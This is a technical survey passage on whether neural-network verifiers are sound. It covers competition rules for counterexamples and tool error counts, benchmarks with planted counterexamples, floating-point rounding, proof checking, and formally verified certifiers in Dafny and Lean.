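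Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that replaced this in 2026. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers run the network on it with fixed software on a CPU, and the counterexample is fully valid if the output violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, because rounding could explain the difference, but the result cannot be used against another tool that reported a proof.

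The new rule rejects the point (1.0001, 0). A tool still receives full points if it submits (1, 0), where the margin is 0.00001, or if it proves the property. The organizers acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so the fixed software makes borderline decisions repeatable but not necessarily right.

The 2026 report counts incorrect results together with missing counterexamples, so its figures are not counts of false proofs:

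| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate is an early implementation, and its developer blames part of the result on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The other five tools, including the runner-up Vibecheck, had no recorded errors.

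A low error count is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because the organizers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, and the table lists only two errors.

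### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

A more direct test uses problems with known answers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that the tool Marabou reported proofs for an entire set of vision transformers in the 2023 competition, and that these results later turned out to be unsound. No other tool had found a counterexample for any of the networks.

Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the edge of the perturbation set while resisting attacks everywhere else. They limited the margin by which the wrong class wins, because a large error would be easier for an attack to find. They kept only counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a gradient attack with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps could find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined, the average distance from a counterexample to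 a correctly classified input was less than 0.001. They also included ordinary problems without planted counterexamples so that developers could not assume that every property is false.

The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. On one network with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image by their averages, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine false properties when it split neurons and six when it split the input. NeuralSAT made similar errors. Both tools relied on auto_LiRPA, which treated the patches as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for a tanh network and two vision transformers, for reasons still unknown.

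The pooling error was a programming mistake that greater numerical precision would not have prevented. The pen-and-paper proof that linear bounds are sound does not cover mistakes in the code. A verifier with such a mistake can also pass the benchmark, because each network tests only the operations it contains. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of the benchmark for the 2025 competition in which every property was false, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug.

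### Accounting for rounding

The simplest response is to add a safety buffer, for example by verifying at a radius of 0.1 but claiming robustness only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless someone proves that the buffer exceeds the rounding error, and Zombori and colleagues' switch shows how large that error can be.

A verifier can compute the necessary allowance by outward rounding, also called directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the three-digit example, the partial sums lie in [100, 101] and then [100, 102], and the margin lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. This range contains the exact value of 0.3, but it also contains negative values, so the verifier has to report "unknown". DeepPoly uses outward rounding. The developers of PyRAT state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, though in the 2026 competition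 it ran on a machine with a GPU.

Outward rounding requires extra operations and loosens the bounds, usually only slightly. The user still has to trust that the deployed program computes as the analysis assumes. According to Jia and Rinard, switching to Winograd convolutions or a lower-precision number format can invalidate the guarantee. They recommend stating which implementations such a verifier's results cover. Zombori and colleagues point out that parallel addition can happen in exponentially many orders, and the proof must cover them all. Libraries that fix the order remove this uncertainty, but *TAO* describes the performance loss and engineering effort they involve as non-trivial.

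Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot affect its output. Suppose all activations and weights are multiples of 0.1. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of 0.01. If the computed sum is off by less than 0.005, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. The user must trust that the error stays below 0.005 and train a network that works with such coarse values. Jia and Rinard found much less research on training and verifying these networks than on ordinary ones.

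#### Verifying the finite-precision program

A verifier can also prove properties of the rounded computation itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this problem, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does so for Lipschitz certificates. Such a proof needs no separate allowance for rounding, but the user still has to trust the verifier, the compiler and the hardware.

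Verification is probably harder in the worst case for finite-width arithmetic than for exact arithmetic. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that the finite-width problem is PSPACE-complete when the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, which contains the corresponding problem for exact ReLU networks, and most researchers believe PSPACE is larger than NP.

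### Proofs that a small program can check

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic is a large program that may contain bugs. It can write down its proof for a much simpler program to check, so that the code that searched for the proof no longer needs to be trusted. For the running example with c = 2.5, the proof would list the three cases from the section on branch and bound and a linear lower bound on the margin for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the square, that each bound is valid, and that none falls below 0.5, which takes a few additions and comparisons with exact fractions.

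To produce a proof, the verifier must record a bound for the case at the end of every branch, and a search can generate thousands of subproblems. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to particular tools and cannot check the answers of most others. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof about the exact function does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

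#### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues proved a certifier's code correct in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check whether a program meets its specification. They had found serious flaws in the program Leino and colleagues used for their Lipschitz certificates. In one test, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next. This hardly changes the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the program computed far smaller ones. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, yet Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

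A second bug made the program certify, at every radius, any output whose class scores were all equal. A third flaw came from rounding, which made the computed Lipschitz constant zero for networks with tiny weights. The design was also unsound because it used an iterative method to estimate how much each layer can stretch its input, and that method is not guaranteed to give an upper bound.

The Dafny certifier applies the same kind of check as Leino and colleagues' networks, but it computes with exact fractions and gets its Lipschitz bounds by multiplying proven limits on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. It has to compute these bounds only once per network, so it can use a slower, sound method.

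Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, so they chose Lipschitz bounds over more complex methods such as linear relaxation. Their certifier covers only fully connected ReLU networks, and its bounds can be loose because it multiplies the layers' Lipschitz bounds together. Users still have to trust Dafny and its compiler. The theorem also assumes that the network's scores are computed in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network computes them with rounding. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

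#### Checking linear bounds in Lean

TorchLean applies this approach to interval bounds and CROWN inside Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. An outside solver can search for the linear bounds on fast hardware. TorchLean then checks the resulting certificate against the network's definition in Lean, so users do not have to trust the solver.

The definition matters because verifiers usually work on an exported copy of a network, and George and colleagues list ways the copy can differ from the original. If the two treat the border of an image differently, for example, the certificate may be correct only for the copy. TorchLean uses one computational graph for running the network, computing gradients and checking bounds. It can interpret that graph with exact numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers, so a theorem can state which arithmetic it covers.

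To use these checks, developers have to write their network in Lean or import it, using only operations that TorchLean supports. The proofs don't cover GPU code. TorchLean explicitly marks each call to it, and anyone who runs the network on a GPU still has to trust that code and the chip.
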